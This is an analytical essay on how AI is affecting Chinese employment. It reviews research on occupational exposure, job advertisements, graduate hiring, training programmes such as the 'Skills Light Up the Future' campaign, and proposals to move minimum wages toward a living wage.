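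Most such measures rely on American descriptions of jobs, but a "sales" or "administrative assistant" job in China may involve different work. Zhang Dandan, a Peking University economist, and colleagues therefore built a Chinese measure in 2025, which Li and Wang describe in their review. They used about 1.25 million advertisements on the recruitment site Zhaopin from January 2018 to May 2024. They matched the duties in each advertisement to 2,087 work activities in an American database and used an AI tool to score how far a language model could take over each activity. They then weighted the activities by their importance to the job and averaged the results for each occupation. The Chinese ranking of occupations was close to the American one.

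*How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?* (Zhang, 2025) ranks accountants, auditors, editors, sales engineers and programmers near the top, and cleaners, porters, restaurant chefs and dishwashers near the bottom. This ranking fits Cai's October statement that AI was starting with relatively high-end jobs better than it fits his June view that the weakest workers were losing out first.

An earlier study from Cai's academy, Jia Peng and Du Yang's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2024), reached a similar ranking. Jia and Du used the China Urban Labor Survey and found that professional and technical staff were the most exposed, while manufacturing workers were less so. They expected no significant effect on China's overall employment in the short term, partly because China has a different mix of jobs from the United States. That forecast has held for two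 years, but it didn't cover particular occupations or the longer term, and they made it before AI agents could do a day's programming on their own.

Results depend heavily on which technology researchers consider. Yi and Zhou cite an estimate by Wang Linhui and colleagues that 19.05% of Chinese employment faces a high risk of replacement. Wang and colleagues trained their model partly on patents, robot numbers and real cases of automation. They found the greatest risk, above 50%, in routine jobs that involve little thinking or contact with people. An index built around language models ranks much of that work near the bottom.

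Exposure is also different from adoption, since an accountant's work may be highly exposed in a firm that never buys AI software. Li and Wang report that China's economic census, which covered AI use for the first time, found that about 20% of firms used it. About a quarter of listed companies had adopted generative AI by the end of 2025, and 25.5% of small businesses used AI in early 2026. Yet Yi and Zhou cite another survey in which about 75% of firms in Greater China said they used AI in 2024. These figures depend heavily on which firms are surveyed and what counts as use. If the census is closer to the truth, many exposed workers have employers that have barely started using AI.

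### What employers advertise for

Job advertisements show changes in demand sooner than unemployment figures do, and they describe the work in detail. The most hopeful Chinese result comes from Hu Lianyi and colleagues (2026), whose study Li and Wang summarise. They combined online advertisements with patents and split each occupation's exposure to AI into three parts: tasks AI learns easily, as a measure of replacement; tasks that are hard for it to learn, as a measure of AI helping workers; and new tasks, as a measure of job creation. They estimate that AI added a net 1.137 million posts between 2016 and 2021, or 2.6% of all new posts on the recruitment platforms.

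That period ended before ChatGPT was released, so the result is about earlier kinds of AI, which could do much less of an office worker's job. Demand rose most for people with experience, science or engineering training and a mix of skills. It rose for people with mid-level schooling and those with postgraduate degrees, but not for the large group with only a bachelor's degree.

Mo Yiqing and colleagues (2026) used the largest sample, 73 million advertisements that 2.54 million firms placed on the recruitment site 51job between 2014 and 2024. Jobs requiring AI skills paid about 8% more on average, and employers usually wanted those skills together with other abilities, such as data analysis, financial knowledge or good writing. This gives some support to Cai's wish for training that complements AI, although workers with AI skills may differ from others in ways that also raise their pay. Workers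 who take only a short course in using a chatbot may not earn the same premium.

*How is AI reshaping the employment market?* (Zhang and Li, 2025) compares jobs advertised on Zhaopin before and after ChatGPT's release. Li Qiang, the second author, is a vice president of the company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as data analysis and content creation, applications rose and employers replied to a smaller share of them. Employers also listed more tasks in their advertisements and asked for more complex skills. Zhang and Li conclude that employers became more selective. Weaker demand for workers would produce the same pattern, because more people would compete for each job.

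They also found that mismatch between applicants and jobs eased in the occupations most exposed to AI, which Cai's diagnosis would not predict. Across their whole sample, mismatch was getting worse, and 40% to 45% of applications came from people who were overqualified or had studied an unrelated subject. Yu Hang and colleagues (2026) also found a relative fall in overqualification in the most exposed occupations, using about 1.62 million records of applicants matched with jobs between January 2021 and July 2025. These results don't refute Cai, because his structural mismatch is a broader problem that includes vacancies nobody can fill. But they suggest that AI can improve the fit between workers and jobs by keeping more people out. For example, employers who ask for exactly the right degree will hire fewer mismatched people while leaving the applicants they reject still in need of work.

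Zhang's research on skills also casts doubt on Cai's recommendation to teach soft skills and emotional intelligence, which he made because machines lack them. Zhang found that employers were asking less often for communication skills, learning ability, emotional intelligence, adaptability and critical thinking, and more often for professional expertise, management, problem-solving and collaboration. Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to what a job needs, and employers may have stopped listing qualities that everyone claims to have. Even so, a training programme built around empathy would be risky on present evidence.

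The damage is clearest in freelance work. Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan (2026) studied more than five million advertisements for part-time work from July 2022 to June 2023. In the most exposed jobs, which included translation, writing, design and programming, daily pay fell by about 19.9% after ChatGPT appeared. They attributed the fall to weaker demand from firms and found no short-term rise in the number of people offering such work.

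I would not be surprised by some fall, given how well language models translate, but the timing calls for caution.

China dropped its zero-COVID controls in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Reopening helped restaurants and shops more than it helped online editing, so jobs exposed to AI could have fallen behind for other reasons. The study also covers only the first seven months after the release, when few Chinese firms can have reorganised their work around AI.

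Firms may also be changing the kind of contract they offer. Liu Xing and colleagues (2025) found that when a firm's exposure to AI rises by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), flexible workers' share of its labour demand rises by 1.13 percentage points. The researchers think firms combine AI with cheaper flexible workers to replace full-time staff with little education or experience. The effect is small, but it supports Cai's argument that protection tied to a regular employer will reach fewer people.

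Li and Wang describe some limits that all these studies share. Job advertisements show whom firms say they want to hire, but not whom they already employ or dismiss. They also cover young, well-educated city workers better than people in traditional industries. Studies based on exposure to AI usually compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones. If advertisements rise by 5% in the first group and 15% in the second, the study will find a negative effect of ten percentage points, even though employers are advertising more jobs of both kinds.

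Research on industrial robots shows how hard it is to infer effects on employment across the economy from studies of individual firms. Yi and Zhou report one Chinese study in which robots reduced firms' demand for labour and another in which firms that used robots hired more people because they produced more. With robots or AI, a growing firm may take customers from rivals, and a study that covers only firms using the technology would not count the rivals' job losses.

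### Layoffs and new AI work

The Star's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) describes the case of Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs. Two weeks later, the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues.

The order of events suggests that AI did the work of 160 people, but does not prove it. The company may have been short of money, or its managers may have cut staff in the hope that AI would fill the gap later. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether the company kept producing as much software and whether it later hired replacements. The difference matters for policy because a firm that cut too early may hire again, though the workers lose their pay either way. One case also cannot show how common such layoffs are. The government's planned survey of AI and jobs could help if it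 includes a question about why firms cut staff.

Data on new jobs are also hard to interpret. By the end of September 2025, China's seven official data annotation bases employed about 85,000 people, according to government figures that Li and Wang cite. Annotators label text, pictures and recordings so that AI systems can learn from them. These jobs exist because of AI, but they make up less than 0.02% of urban employment, and dismissed programmers are unlikely to want them.

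### Are young and older workers hit first?

Unemployment can hold steady despite the signs of damage in some occupations, because the damage is small relative to the labour market. China's urban labour force is roughly 500 million people. If AI put 500,000 programmers, translators and designers out of work, the unemployment rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, no more than it moved between September and October. Many of them would soon find a few hours of other paid work and count as employed again. Cai could therefore be right that harm is building up quietly, but unemployment could also be steady because he is wrong.

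The advertisement studies disagree mainly because they cover different periods and kinds of work. Hu and colleagues found growth in the years before ChatGPT, while Zhang and Jiang found falling pay among freelancers just after its release. Neither result is a good guide to 2026, when AI can do far more than it could then.

Cai's case about young workers is plausible, but the age pattern he cites existed long before AI. In June, Caixin Global reported his point that China's employment rate is highest in middle age and lower among younger and older people. That is normal, since many young people study and many older people retire.

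The most direct evidence on young workers comes from abroad. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to other workers, while employment of more experienced staff in those occupations held steady or grew. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms using generative AI cut junior hiring after 2023, with graduates of middle-ranking universities among the worst affected. Li and Wang, who report both results, explain that beginners do much of the standard work that AI handles well, such as gathering information and checking documents. Beginners also learn the job by doing this work, so a firm that stops hiring them saves money now but may run short of experienced staff in ten years.

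No comparable study yet exists for China, and Li and Wang list one as a priority for future research. The Chinese evidence is indirect, but most of it agrees with the American findings. Employers in exposed occupations ask for more skills and reply to fewer applicants, and earlier AI raised demand for experience. Taken together, the evidence from both countries suggests that AI is probably already making it harder for some Chinese graduates to find a first job. No one knows how much of the 17.2% is due to AI, and the large number of graduates is probably still the bigger cause.

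The evidence that AI threatens older workers' jobs is weaker. Earlier Chinese studies found that older workers, migrants and people with little schooling faced a higher risk from automation, but language models threaten a different set of jobs. They are unlikely to replace a 58-year-old cleaner, and employers increasingly want the experience that an accountant of that age has. Cai's worry about digital tools is reasonable, but none of these studies measures how many older people lose work because of them. Capable robots would increase the risk to older workers, since they could take over the cleaning, carrying and kitchen work that language models cannot do.

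## Evaluations of job training

Cai's main remedy for workers whose skills lose value is training, and China already subsidises millions of courses a year. Officials judge the courses largely by how many people finish them and earn certificates, which are weak evidence of whether anyone found a better job. Most of the better evidence comes from abroad. It suggests that substantial courses raise earnings for some workers, usually after a delay, but it supports only part of Cai's proposals.

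### The "Skills Light Up the Future" campaign

In March 2025 the labour and finance ministries launched a national training campaign that will run until the end of 2027. It gives priority to rural migrants, graduates who left university without a job, the registered unemployed and people with particular difficulty finding work, according to CCTV News's *The Three-Year "Skills Light Up the Future" Training Campaign Is Here* (2025). Officials find out which workers employers need, pay for training, test the trainees and help them look for jobs, a method they call "four in one".

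In July 2025 a State Council group set a target of more than 30 million subsidised trainees by the end of 2027, according to Lexis China's *China to Launch Large-scale Vocational Skills Enhancement Training* (2025). *A Package of Policies to Stabilise Employment and Protect Rights* (Chen Hanyang, 2026) reports that the government subsidised over 11 million training places in 2025. The government's target for 2026 is more than 10 million, according to Qiu Chaoyi's *People's Daily* commentary *Seizing Three Employment Opportunities amid Industrial Change* (2026). So the government is not planning the substantial increase that Cai wants. The annual figures count enrolments, so a person who takes two courses counts twice. Even if each place went to a different person, 11 million places would cover only about one in 43 people employed in urban areas.

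The ministry also announced five training drives for 2026, covering AI skills, young people, care work for rural migrants, electric and other new-energy vehicles, and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft.

Local governments decide which courses to subsidise. Under the *Implementation Plan for the "Skills Light Up the Future" Training Campaign* (2025), issued by Fujian province's human resources department, officials ask employers what skills they lack, publish a list of courses by the end of June each year, and select training providers from those that apply. Workers then choose from the list. According to the human resources bureau in the city of Wuxi, its 2025 catalogue had 341 entries, each leading to a certificate. This is a wide choice, but a worker who wants to learn a new skill that isn't listed may have to wait for the next catalogue.

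Cai wants training to be a public service for the whole population. Eligibility is already broad in some places but still depends on a person's status. Officials in the Ningxia region announced six eligible groups for 2025, plus certain employees, and set aside 2,000 of 20,000 planned places for people in new forms of work. Under rules issued in 2025, Shanghai subsidises training for flexible workers, but those from other provinces qualify through the city's pension and health insurance for employees. A courier from Anhui who pays into neither would apparently not qualify.

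Several groups share the cost of training. Employment subsidy funds come from the general public budget, according to the Guizhou finance department's spending rules. Local governments also use the unemployment insurance fund, which employers and workers pay into. The labour ministry and seven other bodies (2025) told officials to draw on firms' training budgets and workers' own payments as well. Fujian encourages government, employers and trainees to split the cost where conditions allow.

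The amounts are small. Under a 2025 notice from the labour ministry, an employee or benefit claimant with at least twelve months of unemployment insurance can receive up to 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 yuan for a certificate, depending on its level. People can normally receive one payment a year, though provinces may allow two more for skills in short supply.

Cai calls for longer courses and no arbitrary limit on attendance, which is very different from current practice. Wuxi pays for a total of three courses per person, so someone who retrained at 25, 33 and 41 would get no more funded courses in the last twenty years of their career. In a 2026 project for priority industries, Fujian officials required only 20 hours of teaching, about half a working week.

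Cai also has a broader idea of human capital, which he discussed in *Study Times* on 6 June 2025 and in the article a year later. In his 2024 essay, he wanted training to keep pace with displacement so that people would spend less time between jobs. He also proposed starting free or compulsory education at three or four, when he thinks children best develop non-cognitive abilities such as empathy. That could be good policy, but a child who started in 2027 would not finish university until the mid-2040s.

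In a 2025 paper on ageing, Cai found that workers' fit with available jobs improves with age and then declines, so it is worst for the youngest and oldest. The campaign names graduates as a priority group but not older workers. A 55-year-old may still qualify as unemployed or hard to place, but might need a different course from a new graduate.

### Why certificates are a poor measure

Fujian plans to assess training by whether providers meet their targets, how many trainees earn certificates, how satisfied trainees are and how many find work. The Guangdong human resources department's draft *Action Plan for Large-Scale Vocational Skills Training (2025–2027)* aims for at least 1.5 million subsidised places and at least 1.5 million new certificates over three years. Certificates prove that trainees passed a test, but a provider under pressure to produce them can teach easy subjects or recruit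 people who already have the skill.

Employment after a course is a better measure, but it can also mislead. Suppose 100 graduates take a course that costs 2,000 yuan each, and 70 of them have jobs six months later. If 65 of 100 similar graduates who didn't take the course also have jobs by then, the course produced five extra jobs at a cost of 40,000 yuan each. Crediting the course with all 70 jobs would make the cost appear to be less than 3,000 yuan each.

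The hard part of evaluating a training course is finding out how trainees would have fared without it. The most reliable method is random assignment. When more people apply than a course can take, a lottery decides who gets in, and researchers compare the winners' later earnings with the losers'. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large enough gap in earnings must come from the course.

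Without a lottery, researchers can match each trainee with someone similar who did not train. They might pair two 40-year-old former clerks from the same city with similar schooling and past pay. This removes many differences, but the clerk who signed up may have been more determined to find work. People also often enrol just after their earnings have dropped, and those earnings would have partly recovered without the training.

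Both methods can miss harm to people outside the study. If a trained accountant gets a job that an untrained one would otherwise have filled, the course looks successful even though total employment hasn't changed. This is less of a problem if Cai is right about structural mismatch, because training can then fill jobs that would have stayed vacant, and more of a problem when employers want fewer workers.

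### Results from abroad and from China

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018), the widest survey of this research, combines estimates from more than 200 studies of job programmes, including training, help with job search and subsidised work. On average, the programmes had almost no effect soon after they ended, but a clearer positive effect two to three years later. Programmes that built skills had larger average gains, and women and the long-term unemployed benefited more than others. A government that checks results after six months could therefore close a course whose benefits would have appeared later.

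The American record is worse than this average. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reviews earlier randomised trials of federal programmes that found no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings. It also cites economist David Deming's estimate that about 40% of participants in the current programme end up in low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant.

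Sector-based programmes, which prepare people for jobs in one industry, have done better. Such programmes, including Per Scholas in New York, which trains people for technical jobs in IT, consult employers about what to teach, screen applicants and help trainees find work. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several and found lasting earnings gains of more than a tenth, largely because trainees moved into better-paid industries and occupations. These results are harder to apply to China as a whole because the programmes screen applicants, and a course that works for promising applicants may do much less for a 58-year-old who struggles with a smartphone.

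None of those trials was about AI. The closest study is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which used records from the main US federal job programme between 2012 and 2023. The researchers matched about 108,000 periods of training with people who received only help with job search. The people in each pair left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group and had similar exposure to AI. They were also as similar as possible in age, education, location and other characteristics.

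Over the three quarters after the course, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470, or 14%, more per quarter than their matches, in 2010 prices. Their gain was 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed jobs. Those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained only $1,039. The researchers use "AI-intensive" to mean highly exposed, so the category includes much ordinary office work as well as building or managing AI systems.

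In a later version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for workers from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from courses in skills that complement AI.

These gains are large and the method is careful, but I hesitate to expect similar gains in China. The main results cover only people who had earnings in every quarter observed, so they exclude anyone who trained and then found no work, though dropping that restriction hardly changed the estimates. The exposed trainees were often cashiers, office clerks and customer service staff, and few resembled the young programmers and designers Chinese commentators worry about. The gains were also concentrated in years when American employers were unusually short of workers.

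Card and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with job programmes more likely to show positive effects in a recession. The two results may be compatible, since Card and colleagues looked mostly at whether people found work, and Hyman and colleagues at what they earned once they had it. The difference matters for China because youth unemployment is so high, which makes this a bad time to rely on courses if they help mainly when employers are short of staff.

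Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic about the same American programme. They examined about 23 million records and scored each participant from −1 to 1, based half on the change in wages and half on the change in how routine the person's work was. The median score was 0.01, where zero means no change. About 45% of participants returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation, so most improvement came from higher pay and little from less routine work. Success also became less common with age, which is discouraging for the older workers Cai discusses.

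This is weak evidence against training, however, because the study has no control group and only about 5% of participants received any training. Most got lighter help, such as advice on finding a job. The study also measures exposure to older kinds of automation, so a factory worker who became a translator would count as having moved to less routine work, despite being more exposed to language models. The most useful result is that apprenticeships, in which an employer trains people on the job, had the highest success rate in the programme, though this may partly reflect which applicants employers chose.

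There is much less evidence from China. Benu Bidani and colleagues studied retraining for workers laid off during the reform of state-owned firms, comparing retrained workers with others who had lost their jobs. Retraining helped people find work in Wuhan but had little effect in Shenyang. The study is old, and the workers were very different from today's graduates. But it shows that the same policy can succeed in one city and fail in another, so the more than 11 million training places shouldn't be judged by a single national average.

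### Longer courses, AI skills and public money

The finding that skill-building programmes have larger average gains gives some support to Cai's case for longer courses. A 20-hour course can teach someone to use a particular tool, but it is unlikely to turn a clerk into a nurse or an electrician. But Card and colleagues compared types of programme, not longer and shorter courses in the same subject. A longer course also keeps people out of work while they study, and their living costs during that time can easily exceed the course fee.

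The two or three year wait for results is also a problem because AI may take over the skill in the meantime. Someone who starts a one-year course in January 2027 might not see the full benefit until 2030. This is a reason to favour long courses for work that AI and robots seem unlikely to take over soon, and short ones for software that may change within months. Cai wants training to be longer and its content to be updated faster, but it will be hard to do both for many office skills.

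No study here tests the effect of removing limits on repeat training. Cai's proposal to remove them still makes sense for people whose new occupation also disappears. Governments might reasonably fund retraining whenever a person's job has changed or disappeared, but stop funding people who collect certificates without using them.

His second claim, that training should complement AI, can mean two things. If it means training people for jobs where AI can do many of the tasks, the American results are discouraging, though not hopeless. Trainees who aimed for such jobs still earned more than their matches, and 26% to 34% of trainees, depending on the measure, did better than their matches on both pay and movement into AI-intensive work. Former legal workers, many of them paralegals, were among the best placed to make that move.

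If Cai means that people should build on what they do better than machines, the results support him more. Most of the gain for exposed workers came from moving away from AI. China's drives for care work and new-energy vehicles fit this advice better than its AI drive, although the higher pay that Chinese employers advertise for AI skills suggests that some AI courses could also raise earnings. Only a limited number of people can benefit from moving away from AI, because if millions of displaced office workers train as carers, wages in care will probably fall unless demand grows as fast.

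Cai's case for publicly funded training is strongest for people without an employer. A firm has little reason to train someone it may never hire, and an unemployed person often cannot afford a long course. Firms may also be reluctant to train their own staff, because a worker can take a widely useful skill to a competitor. But if a bank would have taught its staff to use AI anyway, a subsidy only saves the bank money. I would fund training for the unemployed and people without contracts first.

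Apprenticeships and sector-based programmes both depend on employers, who know what they need and can offer jobs at the end, so the evaluations don't show that the state should run the courses. The state could pay most of the cost while employers help choose the content and provide practical training. Fujian already subsidises apprenticeships for new recruits. Chinese scholars have also proposed "skills accounts" that would pool money from the state, employers and workers, partly because of a funding gap.

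### Training for data annotation

State media have promoted data labelling, AI video production and the training of industrial robots as new opportunities, and Opinion No. 29 also relies on retraining. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, reports that people on Chinese social media who retrained as data annotators or AI trainers complain of low pay, repetitive tasks and little chance of promotion, and say employers do not value their certificates. Others ask whether further automation will soon remove these jobs too.

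We can't tell from such posts how common these experiences are, since unhappy trainees have more reason to write. In 2025 the official annotation bases had fewer than one worker for every hundred subsidised training places, so most trainees must have been preparing for something else. A year of labelling medical images could also be a useful start for a graduate who has never had a job, if it leads to work in a hospital or a software firm.

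But the complaint about certificates fits how officials run the campaign. Fujian's 2026 project pays only for courses that lead to a recognised skills certificate, not just a certificate of completion. This should exclude the weakest courses, but it doesn't ensure that employers want the qualification. The province adds 600 yuan for each trainee who finds work, which gives providers a better incentive. But a provider could earn it by placing a former designer in a badly paid annotation job, much as the American programme sends many people into low-paid support work.

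Officials could answer the critics by publishing what trainees on every subsidised course earn one and three years later. When a course has more applicants than places, they could also allocate the places by lottery and track the applicants who miss out. Both measures would cost little compared with subsidising ten million places a year, and would make it easier to stop paying for certificates that employers ignore.

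## Studies of minimum wages and the move to a living wage

Even a good training course does little for a displaced worker if the job it leads to pays too little to live on. Cai proposes gradually raising minimum wages toward living wages. In Shanghai, closing the gap completely would mean raising a minimum-wage worker's take-home pay by about two-thirds. Studies of earlier increases in China suggest that a higher minimum raises low pay with modest job losses, but also encourages firms to buy machines.

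### Minimum wages in 2026

Shanghai has China's highest monthly minimum wage, 2,740 yuan for a full-time employee. Qinghai, on the Tibetan plateau, has a single rate of 2,080 yuan, according to China Briefing (2026), a business information service. Poorer parts of other provinces have lower minimums, such as 1,800 yuan in Hunan's bottom tier. The hourly minimum for part-time workers is 25 yuan in Shanghai and 20 yuan in Qinghai.

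Shanghai's minimum wage is worth more than the comparison suggests. In a 2025 notice, the city's human resources bureau told employers to pay the worker's own social insurance and housing fund contributions on top of it, along with overtime and meal subsidies, so the worker takes home the full 2,740 yuan. Most provinces count those contributions as part of the minimum, so take-home pay there can fall below it.

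The labour law requires provinces to report their minimum wage rates to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to an April 2026 newsletter from the Japanese bank SMBC. Officials are supposed to consider prices, average wages, the state of the local job market and what workers and their dependants need to live on, but no rule requires the minimum wage to cover those needs.

Provinces usually adjust their minimum wages every two or three years. *Minimum Wages Rise Again in Many Places* (*Workers' Daily*, 2026) reports that more than half raised them in 2026, mostly by 100 to 200 yuan. Sichuan's top rate rose from 2,330 to 2,500 yuan (7.3%) on 1 December. Shanghai's last increase, in July 2025, was only 50 yuan (1.9%).

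The minimum wage increases matter most in low-paid services. Xinhua cited a 2025 labour ministry survey in which the lowest-paid tenth of workers in security, shops, hotels, restaurants and residential services earned close to the minimum. Some employers get round the minimum by cutting hours, switching staff to part-time contracts or counting allowances as wages.

### How to calculate a living wage

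Governments, employers and unions agreed on a definition of a living wage at a meeting of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in February 2024, and the ILO's governing body endorsed it in March. Under that definition, a worker must be able to earn a living wage in normal working hours, and the amount depends on the country's circumstances. The agreement does not oblige any country to pay a living wage.

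Unions and employers emphasised different parts of the ILO agreement on living wages. The International Trade Union Confederation, in *ILO agreement on living wage definition "a leap forward for social justice"*, highlighted its call for "incremental progression from minimum wages to living wages", which is almost exactly what Cai proposes. The International Organisation of Employers, in *Employers Welcome ILO Tripartite Consensus on Wage Setting and Living Wages* (2024), stressed that wage setters must also assess the economic environment. A province that kept its minimum wage well below a living wage to protect jobs could therefore still claim to be following the ILO's principles.

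The calculation starts with a family's costs. The ILO's *A methodology to estimate the needs of workers and their families* (2025) prices a basket of food that provides enough calories and nutrients, based on what local households eat. For housing, statisticians score homes on features such as wall materials and access to water, then find the rent of one that just counts as decent. They estimate the cost of health care, education and other needs from what a reference group of households spends.

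The Global Living Wage Coalition, whose estimates many companies use, follows a similar method developed by the economists Richard and Martha Anker. It adds a small margin for emergencies such as illness, and then divides the family's costs among its earners:

living wage = (family's monthly costs ÷ number of full-time earners) + payroll deductions

The number of earners is not always whole, because some adults work part-time or can't find work.

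For Shanghai in 2025, the Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Shanghai, China* assumes a family of 3.5 people with 1.78 full-time earners. Such a family needs 8,142 yuan a month for a basic but decent life, so each earner has to take home 4,574 yuan. Adding payroll deductions brings the living wage to 5,731 yuan.

The minimum wage is 48% of that figure, which overstates the gap because Shanghai's minimum excludes the worker's contributions. In take-home pay, the minimum is 60% of a living wage (2,740 yuan against 4,574 yuan). If all the earners in the coalition's example family were on the minimum, the family would be 3,265 yuan short every month.

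The gap between the minimum wage and a living wage has widened. *Living Wage Update Report* (Andersen, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a Shanghai family needed 7,510 yuan in 2023. With the same number of earners, the minimum wage of 2,690 yuan that took effect that July was about 64% of what each had to take home. Part of the change since then comes from a higher standard in the newer estimate, which updates a 2015 study. *Living Wage Update Report* (Andersen, Delajara and colleagues, 2025) allowed for rising expectations of a decent life as well as for inflation. Average household consumption had nearly doubled in the decade.

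Estimates also differ widely for the same city. The Dutch phone maker Fairphone (2021) published a study that used the Anker method and estimated the living wage in Shenzhen at 6,230 yuan a month. The Global Living Wage Coalition lists 4,401 yuan. Shenzhen's minimum wage of 2,700 yuan is 43% of the first figure and 61% of the second. A government that adopted a living wage as its target would have to choose one method and defend it, and employers and unions would have good reason to dispute its assumptions.

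The number of earners matters most. If both members of the Shanghai couple worked full-time, each would need to take home 4,071 yuan, but a single parent with the same household costs would need to take home 8,142 yuan. A legal minimum can't vary with each worker's family, so even one set at a living wage would leave some families poor and give others more than they need.

Cai's word "progressively" could mean a very long time. If Shanghai raised its minimum wage by 6% a year and family costs rose by 3%, the minimum would take about 18 years to cover those costs, and at the pace of the last increase it would never do so.

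### What earlier increases did to pay and jobs

New national rules in 2004 required local governments to update their minimum wages regularly and raised the penalty for underpayment to between one and five times the wages owed. Local governments then raised their rates by different amounts at different times, which let economists compare employment across places. Suppose two neighbouring counties have similar factories, and one raises its minimum wage by 10% while the other does not. If employment then grows by 3% in the first county and 4% in the second, researchers attribute the one-percentage-point difference to the higher minimum wage.

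Pay at the bottom did rise. Lin and Yun (2016), in *The Effects of the Minimum Wage on Earnings Inequality*, combined data on city minimum wages with a household survey for 2004 to 2009 and found that minimum wage increases narrowed the gap between the lowest-paid tenth and workers in the middle.

The evidence on jobs is less favourable. *Minimum Wages and Employment in China* (Fang and Lin, 2015) matched county minimum wages with household survey data from 16 provinces. It found that increases reduced employment in eastern and central China, and that the losses fell on women, young adults and people with few skills. *Minimum Wages and Firm Employment* (Huang, Loungani and Wang, 2014) compared firms in neighbouring counties between 2000 and 2007 and estimated that a 10% increase in the minimum wage cut employment by about 1%, with larger losses in low-wage firms.

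Mayneris, Poncet and Zhang (2018), in *Improving or Disappearing*, reached a more favourable result. They followed more than 160,000 manufacturers that were operating in 2003 and compared those whose low pay left them most exposed to the new minimums with the rest. Exposed firms were more likely to close. The survivors paid higher wages without cutting jobs or becoming less profitable, because their productivity rose enough to absorb the cost. Productivity also rose across cities, partly because better firms replaced the ones that closed.

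These findings are more compatible than they first appear, because a study of surviving firms leaves out the jobs lost when other firms close, while a household survey includes anyone who is out of work, whatever happened to their employer. For a displaced worker, whether the better firms that replaced the old factory are hiring matters much more than whether the factory became more efficient or went bankrupt.

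Economists usually explain why the losses were not larger by pointing out that a firm can pay workers less than they are worth to it when they have few other employers to choose from. If a cleaner brings in 3,000 yuan a month and earns 2,200, the firm still gains from employing the cleaner at a minimum wage of 2,500. Once the minimum passes 3,000, the firm has a reason to let the cleaner go.

The size of Cai's increase therefore matters. Applying the estimate by Huang and colleagues to a two-thirds rise would give a fall in employment of roughly 5% to 7%, but that calculation is unreliable. Minimum wages also rose quickly in the 2000s, but ordinary wages were growing fast then too. Closing the gap in Shanghai while other pay grew slowly would raise the minimum above the current pay of far more workers, including many who now earn comfortably more than the minimum. The manager of a domestic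 services company in Kunming, which pays staff mostly between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan, told Xinhua that a new minimum of 2,270 yuan was not expected to cause short-term pressure. A minimum of 4,000 yuan would be above the lower end of that pay range.

The firm studies also cover only manufacturers, and the official data behind them leave out small private firms. Most workers paid close to the minimum today are in services. A restaurant can't avoid the cost of a higher minimum by moving to a cheaper province, as a factory might, and it may also find it harder to raise productivity.

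### Would dearer labour speed up automation?

The most serious objection to Cai's living wage proposal is that it could eliminate the jobs it is meant to improve, because each wage increase makes machines cheaper relative to workers.

The Chinese evidence supports the objection. *Firm Response to Competitive Shocks* (Hau, Huang and Wang, 2020) studied manufacturers between 2002 and 2008, using differences in local minimum wages and in how much low-paid labour each firm employed. Minimum wage increases led low-wage firms to replace labour with capital faster and slowed the growth of their workforces. The increases also raised productivity growth, especially in less efficient private and foreign-owned firms, though not in state-owned ones. *Minimum Wage and Corporate Investment* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared manufacturers on either side of county borders and also found that a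 higher minimum wage increased capital investment.

Capital includes lorries and sewing machines, so these results are not specifically about automation. Fan, Hu and Tang (2021) studied robot adoption in *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*. They used customs records to identify firms that imported industrial robots and compared cities with different minimum wages. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised the probability that a firm adopted robots by about 0.1 percentage points, or one extra firm in every thousand.

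That is a small effect, but very few Chinese firms had robots then. Robots have since become cheaper and more capable, so the same increase could push many more firms into buying them. Large firms also tend to automate first, so one firm in a thousand may employ many more than one worker in a thousand. Customs records also miss robots made in China. But a firm that buys a robot may grow and hire people for other work.

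In *People Versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) examined US data from 1980 to 2015 and found that higher minimum wages reduced the share of automatable jobs held by low-skilled workers. Older low-skilled workers in manufacturing were among the worst affected.

How far this applies to AI depends on the job. A minimum wage has almost no influence on whether a company replaces a programmer, who earns several times as much. Language models cost so little to run that adding a few hundred yuan to a clerk's monthly wage will rarely change whether a company replaces the clerk. The wage floor matters more for guards, cleaners, waiters and shop staff, whose work current chatbots mostly can't do but robots may learn to do.

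Suppose a cleaning robot costs 3,600 yuan a month to lease and does the work of one cleaner, who costs the employer 3,000 yuan. The employer keeps the cleaner. If a higher minimum wage raises the cleaner's cost to 4,500 yuan, the employer switches to the robot immediately. But if the lease gets 10% cheaper each year, it will cost 2,916 yuan after two years, and the employer will switch then even if the wage never rises. In this case, the higher minimum wage makes the cleaner lose the job two years sooner.

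Where robots remain clumsy or expensive, by contrast, a higher minimum could raise pay for many years before it led to any job losses. Timing is a problem for Cai because he expects robots to displace manual workers on a large scale, and a living wage phased in over 15 or 20 years might reach its full level just as robots become good enough to do the work. Starting soon with smaller increases, and reviewing employment in the affected occupations before each further one, would be less risky than following a fixed path to a distant target.

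Zhou Qingjie of Beijing Technology and Business University told Xinhua that normal minimum wage adjustments would not cause large-scale job replacement, because China keeps each one within a reasonable range. The evidence broadly supports his view of normal adjustments but is much less reassuring about the larger ones that a living wage would need.

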